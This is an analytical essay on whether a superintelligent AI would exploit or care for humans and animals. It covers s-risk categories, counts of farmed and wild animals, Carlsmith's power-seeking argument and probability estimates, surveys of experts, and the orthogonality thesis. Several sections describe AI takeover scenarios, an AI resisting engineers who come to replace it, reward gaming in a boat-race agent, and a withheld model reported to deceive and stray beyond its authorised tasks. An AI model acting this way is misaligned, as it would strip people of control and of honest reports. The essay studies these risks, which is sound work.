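# Would advanced AI exploit living beings or serve their welfare?

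## The question, its terms and the two claims compared

Researchers disagree about how an artificial intelligence much more capable than humanity would treat people and other animals. Some fear it would treat them as people treat farmed animals. On an average day people slaughter about 202 million chickens and 900,000 cows, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* (2023). Farmers bred most of these animals because they were useful, and considered their welfare mainly where it affected the yield. If an AI had the power over people that farmers have over chickens, it might treat people the same way, and the chickens might be no better off. Others expect such an AI to cure disease, end poverty and perhaps spare animals too.

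Both expectations concern superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems fall short of that, but they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

An AI is misaligned if its goals or conduct go seriously against what its developers intended. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of the field, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse and systemic risks. In misuse, a person directs a working system to do harm. Systemic risks arise from how AI fits into economies and institutions, without any one system misbehaving. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world without human consent. Experts dispute how likely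 this is. A takeover could end in human extinction or in disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future.

Living beings are humans and other animals with biological bodies. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, which is hard to establish for many animals. Fishcount (2026), a project that estimates how many aquatic animals people kill, describes eight criteria that Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed in 2021 for judging whether an animal feels pain. They include having nerve cells that detect injury, weighing a threat against a reward, and behaving in ways that show the animal values a painkiller when injured. Each criterion an animal meets makes it more likely that the animal feels pain, but none is conclusive. Birch's group recommended that UK law treat octopuses and their relatives, and the crustacean order that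 includes crabs and shrimps, as sentient. Other researchers have since applied the same framework to insects and concluded that at least some might feel pain.

A digital mind is a program that might be sentient, such as a detailed simulation of a person or an animal. On some theories of consciousness, such a program could suffer, though the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that this is philosophically controversial. Digital minds matter here because a computer could run more of them than any farm could hold animals.

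### How bad an outcome can be

The usual scale for outcomes of this size comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts risks by scope and severity and treats probability as a third dimension. Scope rises from personal through local and global to trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity rises from imperceptible to endurable (significant harm that does not ruin quality of life) and crushing (death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. They threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of what it could have become.

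Bostrom wrote one more level of severity, "hellish", beyond the edge of the grid, but gave no example of it. Sotala and Gloor (2017) developed the idea in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In one survey they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients who responded rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor admit that such answers are mostly predictions about states the patients had not experienced, so they add that some people in bad enough health choose euthanasia where it is legal. They reason that a civilisation can likewise face something worse than extinction.

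| Scope | Endurable | Crushing | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | Extended torture, then death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide | |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny | A global hellscape |

Bostrom defines global scope as the entire human population, so the slaughter of tens of billions of chickens a year has no category of its own. A question about living beings in general needs a measure that does not depend on species. Sotala and Gloor provide one with the suffering risk, or s-risk, which they define as a risk of severe suffering so widespread that it would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead requires the suffering to be significant relative to the size of the whole long-term future. If that future is large enough, an outcome could involve far more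 suffering than Earth's entire past and still not meet this second definition.

Sotala and Gloor then distinguish three kinds of bad outcome, using a deliberately crude score of +1 for a mostly happy life, 0 for no life, and −1 for a mostly unhappy one. Invented figures illustrate how the three kinds differ.

In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of a very large population suffers so terribly that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Suppose that history contains one trillion hellish lives, and that a future civilisation has 10^18 members, of whom 99.9% are happy and 0.1% live hellish lives. The civilisation would contain 10^15 hellish lives, a thousand times the historical total, but its overall welfare would still be strongly positive.

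A net suffering outcome requires only that, at some time, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. If 6 billion of 10 billion people are unhappy and 4 billion are happy, the score is −2 billion, although the suffering is not astronomical in scale. If the next ten generations each consist of 10 billion happy people, the running total rises to +98 billion.

In a pan-generational net suffering outcome it never recovers. Let all ten later generations repeat the split of six to four, and the total over eleven generations is −22 billion. (A negative total requires at least one negative generation, so an outcome of this kind always contains a net suffering outcome. The reverse does not hold.)

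The distinctions matter because moral theories treat the cases differently. Sotala and Gloor argue that classical utilitarians might accept an astronomical or a net suffering outcome in exchange for a still larger amount of happiness, but would want to avoid a pan-generational one under all circumstances. Suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, makes such a trade-off much harder to accept.

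All these definitions refer to people. If they included every sentient animal, anyone who thinks most wild animals' lives are bad on balance would have to conclude that a net suffering outcome already exists.

### The baseline

Whether an AI would increase suffering depends on how much there is now, which nobody has measured. A common way to gauge suffering is to multiply its severity, its duration and the number of animals affected. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) adopts this method from an animal protection society. Reasonable estimates exist only for the number of animals affected.

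The figures for land animals are the most reliable. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a total of 87.9 billion slaughtered in 2024. That was about 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens, and ducks alone outnumbered sheep, pigs and cows combined. The true total is higher because slaughter statistics omit the male chicks that the egg industry kills (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*).

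Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight. Mood and Brooke divided the recorded catch of each species by the estimated weight of one fish. They found these weights through internet searches and, where they found none, used an average from related species. The upper end of their estimate is twice the lower end. The estimate leaves out illegal catches, fish that crews throw back and fish that die in lost gear. It also depends heavily on one small species, the Peruvian anchoveta, which makes up 28% of the total. The estimate ends in 2019, but Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports a wild catch of 92 million tonnes in 2024, which is within the range of annual catches since the late 1980s. Unless the mix of species has changed a lot, the older estimate is probably still about right.

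The number of farmed fish killed each year is rising much faster. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* that it grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019, to about 124 billion. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* extends the series to 2022.

The number of wild animals is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* has a table of self-described amateur estimates, in which the range for wild fish spans a factor of a hundred or more. Soil animals have been studied more closely. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined thousands of measurements from around 500 sites into an estimate of soil arthropod numbers that they consider accurate to within a factor of two. About 95% of these animals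 are mites and springtails.

| Group | Estimate | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion | killed in 2024 | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish | 130 billion (86–180 billion) | killed in 2022 | Fishcount |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | caught per year, 2000–2019 | Mood and Brooke |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (310–950 billion) | killed in 2022 | Fishcount |
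| Wild-caught shrimps and prawns | 25 trillion (6.5–66 trillion) | caught in 2020 | Fishcount |
| Wild birds | 100–400 billion | alive at one time | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild mammals | 100 billion–1 trillion | alive at one time | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild fish | 10 trillion–1 quadrillion or more | alive at one time | Reducing Suffering |
| Soil arthropods | about 10^19 | alive at one time | Rosenberg and colleagues |

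For short-lived species, the number of animals that die each year is much larger than the number alive at one time. If ant and aphid populations were equal and stable, over 200 times as many aphids as ants would die, according to *Counting animals*.

Any claim that AI would multiply suffering needs a baseline, which depends heavily on which animals are sentient. People kill roughly 1.9 trillion land animals and fish a year, taking the middle of each range, and including crustaceans raises that total about fifteenfold. An AI that kept all 8 billion people in misery would cause a catastrophe without parallel, but its victims would number only about a third of the roughly 24 billion land animals on farms at any one time. To multiply the world's total suffering, it would have to cause suffering much worse or longer than what animals undergo now, or bring far more beings into existence.

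### The two claims

The exploitation claim, put as an argument, has five premises:

1. AI gains control of the world.
2. It does not care about the welfare of living beings.
3. It lets them live.
4. It has a use for them.
5. That use causes more suffering than exists today.

Exploitation here means keeping or breeding beings because they are useful, with no regard for their welfare except where it affects their usefulness. The conclusion needs all five premises, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it. For illustration only, if each were 80%, the product would be about 33%; at 50% each, it would be about 3%. Multiplying five separately guessed probabilities would be wrong because the premises affect one another's likelihood. For example, indifference makes an AI less likely to spare living beings, while having a lasting use for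 them makes it more likely to do so.

Modern farming shows that the combination is possible. Humans control the lives of chickens, mostly disregard their welfare, breed them in enormous numbers and have a use for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats factory farming as the nearest precedent for an s-risk. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020, while human lives plausibly got better on average. The precedent is weaker evidence about machines, because people use chickens for food and an AI does not need to eat.

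The fifth premise also requires less suffering than an s-risk does. Tripling today's suffering would satisfy it, but the total could still be far less than all that animals have suffered in the history of life.

The welfare claim has three premises:

1. AI stays guided by good values.
2. Those values cover humans, and perhaps animals.
3. It acts on them.

This argument does not require people to stay in charge. An AI might serve welfare under human control or while holding power itself. Human-aligned AI reliably does what people want or what is good for them, which can include making chicken cheaper even if chickens suffer for it. Animal-inclusive alignment means designing AI to give weight to the welfare of animals as well as people. A developer could succeed at human alignment and miss this further aim entirely. Another danger is a near miss, in which an AI has almost the right values but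 the error makes the result worse than if the AI were indifferent to welfare.

So the two claims are not exact opposites, since both would be false if an AI killed every living being. If a human-aligned AI helped people run larger and harsher farms, it would serve humans well but increase animal suffering, without any takeover. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that, for s-risks in general, aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent them.

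### Four kinds of harm

Talk of AI "treating us like animals" conflates several things that people do to animals. One is killing them, as fishing crews do to more than a trillion wild fish a year. An AI might kill living beings because they were in its way, or to take the land and energy they depend on. Killing on that scale would be an existential catastrophe for humans, but it is not in itself an s-risk, because it would end suffering along with everything else.

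Neglect means leaving beings alive but not relieving suffering that one could relieve. Humans neglect most wild animals in this way today. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such suffering a natural s-risk when it occurs on a large scale, because it comes from processes that no agent started.

Exploitation differs from neglect in that the agent keeps or creates the victims for a purpose. Their suffering is still a by-product, which makes it what the Center calls an incidental s-risk, and an exploiter would have no reason to refuse a painless method that took no more resources. A painless method would not serve deliberate cruelty, because the suffering is the aim, whether the motive is malice, revenge or carrying out a threat. The Center classes such cases as agential s-risks.

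An argument that one of these harms is unlikely can also suggest that another is more likely. If an AI had no use for living bodies, it would have less reason to exploit them, but an indifferent AI would also have one less reason to keep anyone alive.

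## How likely an AI takeover is judged to be

The exploitation claim fails if AI never gains control of the world. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Part of this spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because people are estimating different things. Some mean extinction, others mean any permanent loss of control, and only some set a deadline.

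### Why an AI might seek power

The usual argument for expecting a takeover does not assume that an AI would be hostile or ambitious. It concerns any system that plans, in the sense that it predicts the results of possible actions and picks those that best serve a goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out with unusual care. It has five steps:

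1. An AI has a goal that extends well into the future.
2. Power helps with almost any such goal. Money, computing capacity and better technology give the AI more options, and the more options it has, the likelier it is that one of them leads to the outcome it favours. If people switch it off or change its goal, those options disappear.
3. An AI that understands the world well enough can work this out.
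4. If its goal conflicts with what people want, they will try to correct or stop it, so power over people becomes useful too.
5. Unless something in its goals or training rules out such plans, the AI will therefore tend to seek power, and if it is capable enough it may succeed.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference between ordinary harm and power-seeking with an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B might die, but the flaw doesn't threaten humanity. The AI would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who came to replace it. Both could help it keep supplying town A, which it can't do once it is replaced. It would have less reason to do either if its goal ended soon, because power takes time to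 acquire and use.

A looser version of the argument uses the example of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, apparently because people are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people shape the AI systems they build.

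An OpenAI experiment is evidence that a drive to control resources can emerge from training on another goal. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the barricade with a ramp. The hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first, though they had no use for it except to keep it from the seekers. Nobody had tried to discourage the teams from controlling objects, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether developers could train such a drive out.

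The fourth step requires goals that conflict with what people want, and there is fairly good evidence that training can produce them. Developers mostly reward behaviour they can measure, rather than specifying an AI's goals directly, and hope that it matches what they want. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many cases where it did not. OpenAI rewarded one AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it drove in circles and repeatedly crashed instead of finishing. A system that hospitals used in 2019 estimated how ill patients were by predicting the cost of their care. Less money went to the care of Black patients, so the system rated them as less ill than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments but no public example in a real system, and judged the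 evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
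| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

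The takeover estimate is the 5.4% after the fifth premise. The sixth only concerns whether a takeover would ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing, liability and the fear of a backlash would deter developers from releasing systems they had doubts about. On the fifth, $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control of the world.

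Estimates built this way are sensitive to their inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the takeover figure from 5.4% to 12.7%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.9%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. Using many premises may also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any one premise nearly certain, and each added premise then shrinks the product. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. The check was weak because Carlsmith already knew the first answer. The product also omits catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for those.

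In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Both estimates are now dated, since in 2021 the first premise was a guess about technology that might have been decades away. Someone who thinks the AI systems of 2026 have shown the first two premises to be true, and who keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, would put the risk of catastrophe at about 10%.

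### What experts and forecasters estimate

In the most often quoted survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023. One question asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A version of the question with a limit of 100 years produced a mean of 14.4%. The means are much higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures.

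The wording of the question changed the median answer only modestly within this survey. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, respondents saw four differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%. These figures don't isolate the risk of takeover, though, because "future AI advances" could also cause extinction if people used AI to start a war or design a virus.

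Answers can differ much more between audiences than they did here between wordings. Attendees at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the organisers had added a clause about AI developing "unimpeded", so it is hard to say how much of the difference from the 2023 result reflects a change of opinion since then.

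Critics think the 2023 figures overstate researchers' concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an analysis of thousands of researchers' open-ended answers about their worries. Existential risk did not reach the top ten, and only 3% worried about it most. These findings are compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher can hold that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

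*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a takeover is, because someone could hold or reject that view whether they put the chance at 2% or 20%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026, and almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Since language models learn from what people write, this is probably better evidence about published opinion than about the risk.

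The best source for current probabilities is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) who answer new questions in regular rounds. In May and June 2026, its organisers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

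These forecasts concern deaths, so they fit the exploitation claim badly. They would not count a takeover in which AI kept nearly everyone alive, which is the case the claim describes. They might count a war that people fought with AI weapons, even if no AI took over. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

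Much of the disagreement remains after discussion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposed views worked together on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Afterwards, the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
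|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | about 5%, later over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Concerned experts | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | median 2% |
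| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | median 10% |

Individual estimates vary even more widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Grey and Segerie list Yudkowsky's estimated probability of doom as above 95% and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9%. The estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is below 0.01%. Several prominent figures give estimates between 10% and 50%, including Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Paul Christiano (46%).

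Lists like this combine estimates of different events. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI would turn out "catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". An AI-designed pandemic could fit either description. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher made a more precise forecast, giving a chance of over 10% that AI would kill all humans within a decade (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

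People at the two ends of the debate differ mostly in their predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a long-running interview podcast. They found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on what AI can do now and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both disagreements, and some of that evidence became available in 2026.

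### What changed in 2026

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that estimates of the time until AI matches the most competent people at most mental tasks have fallen quickly in recent years. Many people now expect such AI within a decade, and a few say it already exists. Progress could speed up further if each generation of AI helps engineers build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think this cycle is arguably in its early stages already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering.

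The earlier dates matter for Carlsmith's first premise and for how much time people will have to correct mistakes. If they are right, the rapid scenario in the expert panel's forecasts, where the risk by 2100 was five times as high, deserves more weight. They have no direct bearing on whether advanced AI would seek power, and they give no new reason to expect it to be misaligned.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The company's safety chief said that the model fell short of its standards for alignment, and The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A leading developer using current methods had therefore produced a model that misbehaved more than the company would accept. OpenAI also caught the problem and held the model back, which is what optimists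 predict. It is unclear whether the same tests would catch a model that was better at deception, and nothing in the reports suggests that Astra tried to gain power on a large scale. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published in Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The employees have access to evidence that outsiders lack, so their fears should count for something. But "many" is not a measured share, and a model can be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, even if there is no prospect of takeover. Keeping a model inside the company prevents such misuse better than it prevents loss of control, because staff still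 run the model on the company's own computers. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### The main objections

Some sceptics deny that intelligence brings a drive for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker observes that many intelligent people have no wish to dominate anyone. Anthony Zador and LeCun attribute the human desire for power to an evolutionary history that AI does not share. Carlsmith replies that the argument relies only on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but most do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the odds are poor. They hold back partly because they could get little power and others would strongly resist, and a superintelligence might not face the same limits.

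A better version of the evolutionary argument is that evolution never tried to prevent power-seeking, whereas developers can punish it in training whenever they see it. This might produce an AI that pursues a flawed goal but never considers taking power to achieve it. Carlsmith accepts that training such an AI may prove easy. But the AI would have to repeatedly pass over useful plans while understanding the world well enough to see that they would work, and developers cannot punish power-seeking they fail to detect. The assumption that training will fail to prevent power-seeking seems to be the weakest part of the case for takeover, though nobody has shown that it is false.

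LeCun's main objection is that progress will be gradual and people will correct failures as they appear. There is some precedent for this. Carlsmith notes that accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power, and that governments have largely avoided human cloning. A series of worsening AI failures could likewise lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements long before a takeover. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that runaway self-improvement is possible. Present systems can improve parts of their own learning machinery, but only under human direction. He compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, in which scientists have produced many components but never got them to sustain one another.

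Carlsmith's argument, however, requires AI that outperforms people at some of the tasks that confer power, not runaway progress. Klainerman expects machines to overtake people on more and more measures of intelligence. Even if AI advances at a moderate pace, efforts to correct its problems could fail. If safer systems cost more or do less, cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. An AI with long-range goals might also behave well for years after its release, because open defiance would not yet serve those goals. Rendall and colleagues add that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to cut back on safety.

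Progress has also been less gradual than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 round, in which forecasters predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. Before it closed, testers had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts' median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Given this evidence, that date may be too late.

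LeCun also expects many AI systems to compete. He argues that new techniques spread through the industry too quickly for any developer or system to gain a lasting lead, and that people would have AI assistants to filter out manipulation by others. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which one machine suddenly overpowers the world. Carlsmith agrees that rival systems and well-behaved AI could obstruct a takeover, and he gives a low figure for the fifth premise partly because getting power is harder than wanting it. But a takeover does not require a single winner. Humans hold power over chimpanzees even though no one person or government rules the world, and competition among poultry firms has not protected chickens. Rivalry would help people only if enough of the strongest systems were on their side, and the systems may share the same flaws if developers all use similar training methods.

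The remaining objection to every number above is that there is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate a frequency, and forecasters have not shown that they can predict unprecedented events decades ahead. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* collects critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares, including one called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Carlsmith admits to a similar unease, noting that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that the people Carlsmith discusses AI with most are mainly those who already worry about it.

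This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, low ones as well as high. A sceptic would need to know almost as much about future AI to justify 0.01% as Yudkowsky would to justify 95%. Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not support extreme confidence in either direction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise records that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A probability between one and several tens of percent seems defensible, and most of the broad expert groups gave answers in the lower half of that range. Where an estimate falls within it depends mainly on how fast one expects AI to advance and whether one thinks developers can detect bad goals in time.

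The probability of an AI takeover does not measure how much suffering would follow. The most widely used survey question combines extinction, which would end human suffering, with disempowerment, which could prolong it.

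## Whether a powerful AI would care about weaker beings

An AI that took control of the world could still treat people and animals well. The claim that it would exploit them therefore also depends on the second premise, that it would not care about their welfare. It could disregard their welfare without being hostile, just as a builder who drains a marsh can give the frogs' interests no weight without disliking them.

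People doubt this premise for two reasons. Some think that any sufficiently intelligent mind would realise that suffering is bad and act on that, in which case it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence or how. Others expect AI to care because developers train it on human writing, much of which expresses concern for others. The second reason holds only if developers keep building AI roughly as they do now and later training doesn't destroy the concern.

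### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom proposed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, an idea he called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The word "almost" allows for paradoxes, such as a brilliant agent whose goal is to be stupid.

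Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) already contained the standard illustration, a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and resists every attempt to change that goal. It would treat people as raw material. The paper also describes a friendlier superintelligence, whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but Bostrom sees no reason why a machine must be the same. Both examples are consistent with the thesis, so it gives no reason to expect either cruelty or kindness from a powerful AI.

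The orthogonality thesis also concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals and then rely on the much stronger claim that it probably would. The objection is fair. A mother can feel nothing for her child, but nobody would predict this of a particular mother without further evidence. Bostrom's 2012 paper does give a reason to think machines are less likely to care about others. An intelligent member of a social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. This shows only that an AI could lack such concerns, and whether it does depends on how developers make it.

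The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), finds some support for the thesis in current methods. Developers train most leading systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a formula called the reward function scores the system's behavior and the system learns to score higher. Training can make a system excellent at almost any formula, even a trivial one such as a video game score, so skill and goal look independent. Dung treats this as only suggestive, because training fails if rewards come too rarely, and nobody knows whether a system could learn the whole range of real-world tasks from any reward. If broad competence required particular rewards, that would limit the goals a superintelligence could have, though not necessarily to kind ones.

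### Better reasoning and better morals

*The Expanding Circle* (1981), by the philosopher Peter Singer, gives the best-known account of how reasoning might improve morals, though it is about people. Singer argued that human altruism began with relatives and small groups because evolution favoured it there. In his account, people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another, and nobody else accepts "I should get more because I am me" as a reason. They therefore learn to give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position, and then find it hard to say why those reasons should apply only within their tribe, nation or species. Singer concluded that moral concern should extend to every being that can suffer.

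If a superintelligence reasoned better than people, it might extend its concern to more beings than they have. But in Singer's account, people already cared about someone, so consistent reasoning could extend that concern to others. They also needed the approval of others about as powerful as themselves. An AI might not care about anyone to begin with, and if it controlled the world, it would not need such approval.

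Humans have a mixed record of caring for weaker beings. Moral concern has widened greatly in the past few centuries, and most countries now condemn practices they once defended, such as slavery. Yet people have killed more and more land animals for meat since 1970, even as science advanced quickly and arguments for animal welfare became widely available. These arguments seem to have changed what people say about animals more than how farms treat them.

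In a summary of his paper, Dung gives further evidence that intelligence and moral thinking go together. Someone who is better at reasoning and learning in general should also be better at learning about morality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson's observation is weak evidence, because two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis, and many leading scientists were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so they did not need exceptional moral reasoning to oppose Hitler.

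The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and cites evidence that psychopaths have deficits in thinking as well as in morals. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would tend to acquire moral sensitivity, and developers could not easily remove it without damaging the AI's other abilities. The orthogonality thesis would still be strictly true but much less worrying, because an indifferent superintelligence would be possible but unlikely. It is unclear how far findings about human brains apply to machines.

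Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise another objection to the argument for AI risk. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

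Müller and Cannon then test whether a single meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, decide that it was not, and stop. If a superintelligence has general intelligence, it should be able to do at least as much. Anyone who disagrees would have to explain why it could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them and then fail to act, when humans sometimes manage all of this. If the AI has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that it would escape control, since a chess program plays better than any person but cannot do anything outside the game.

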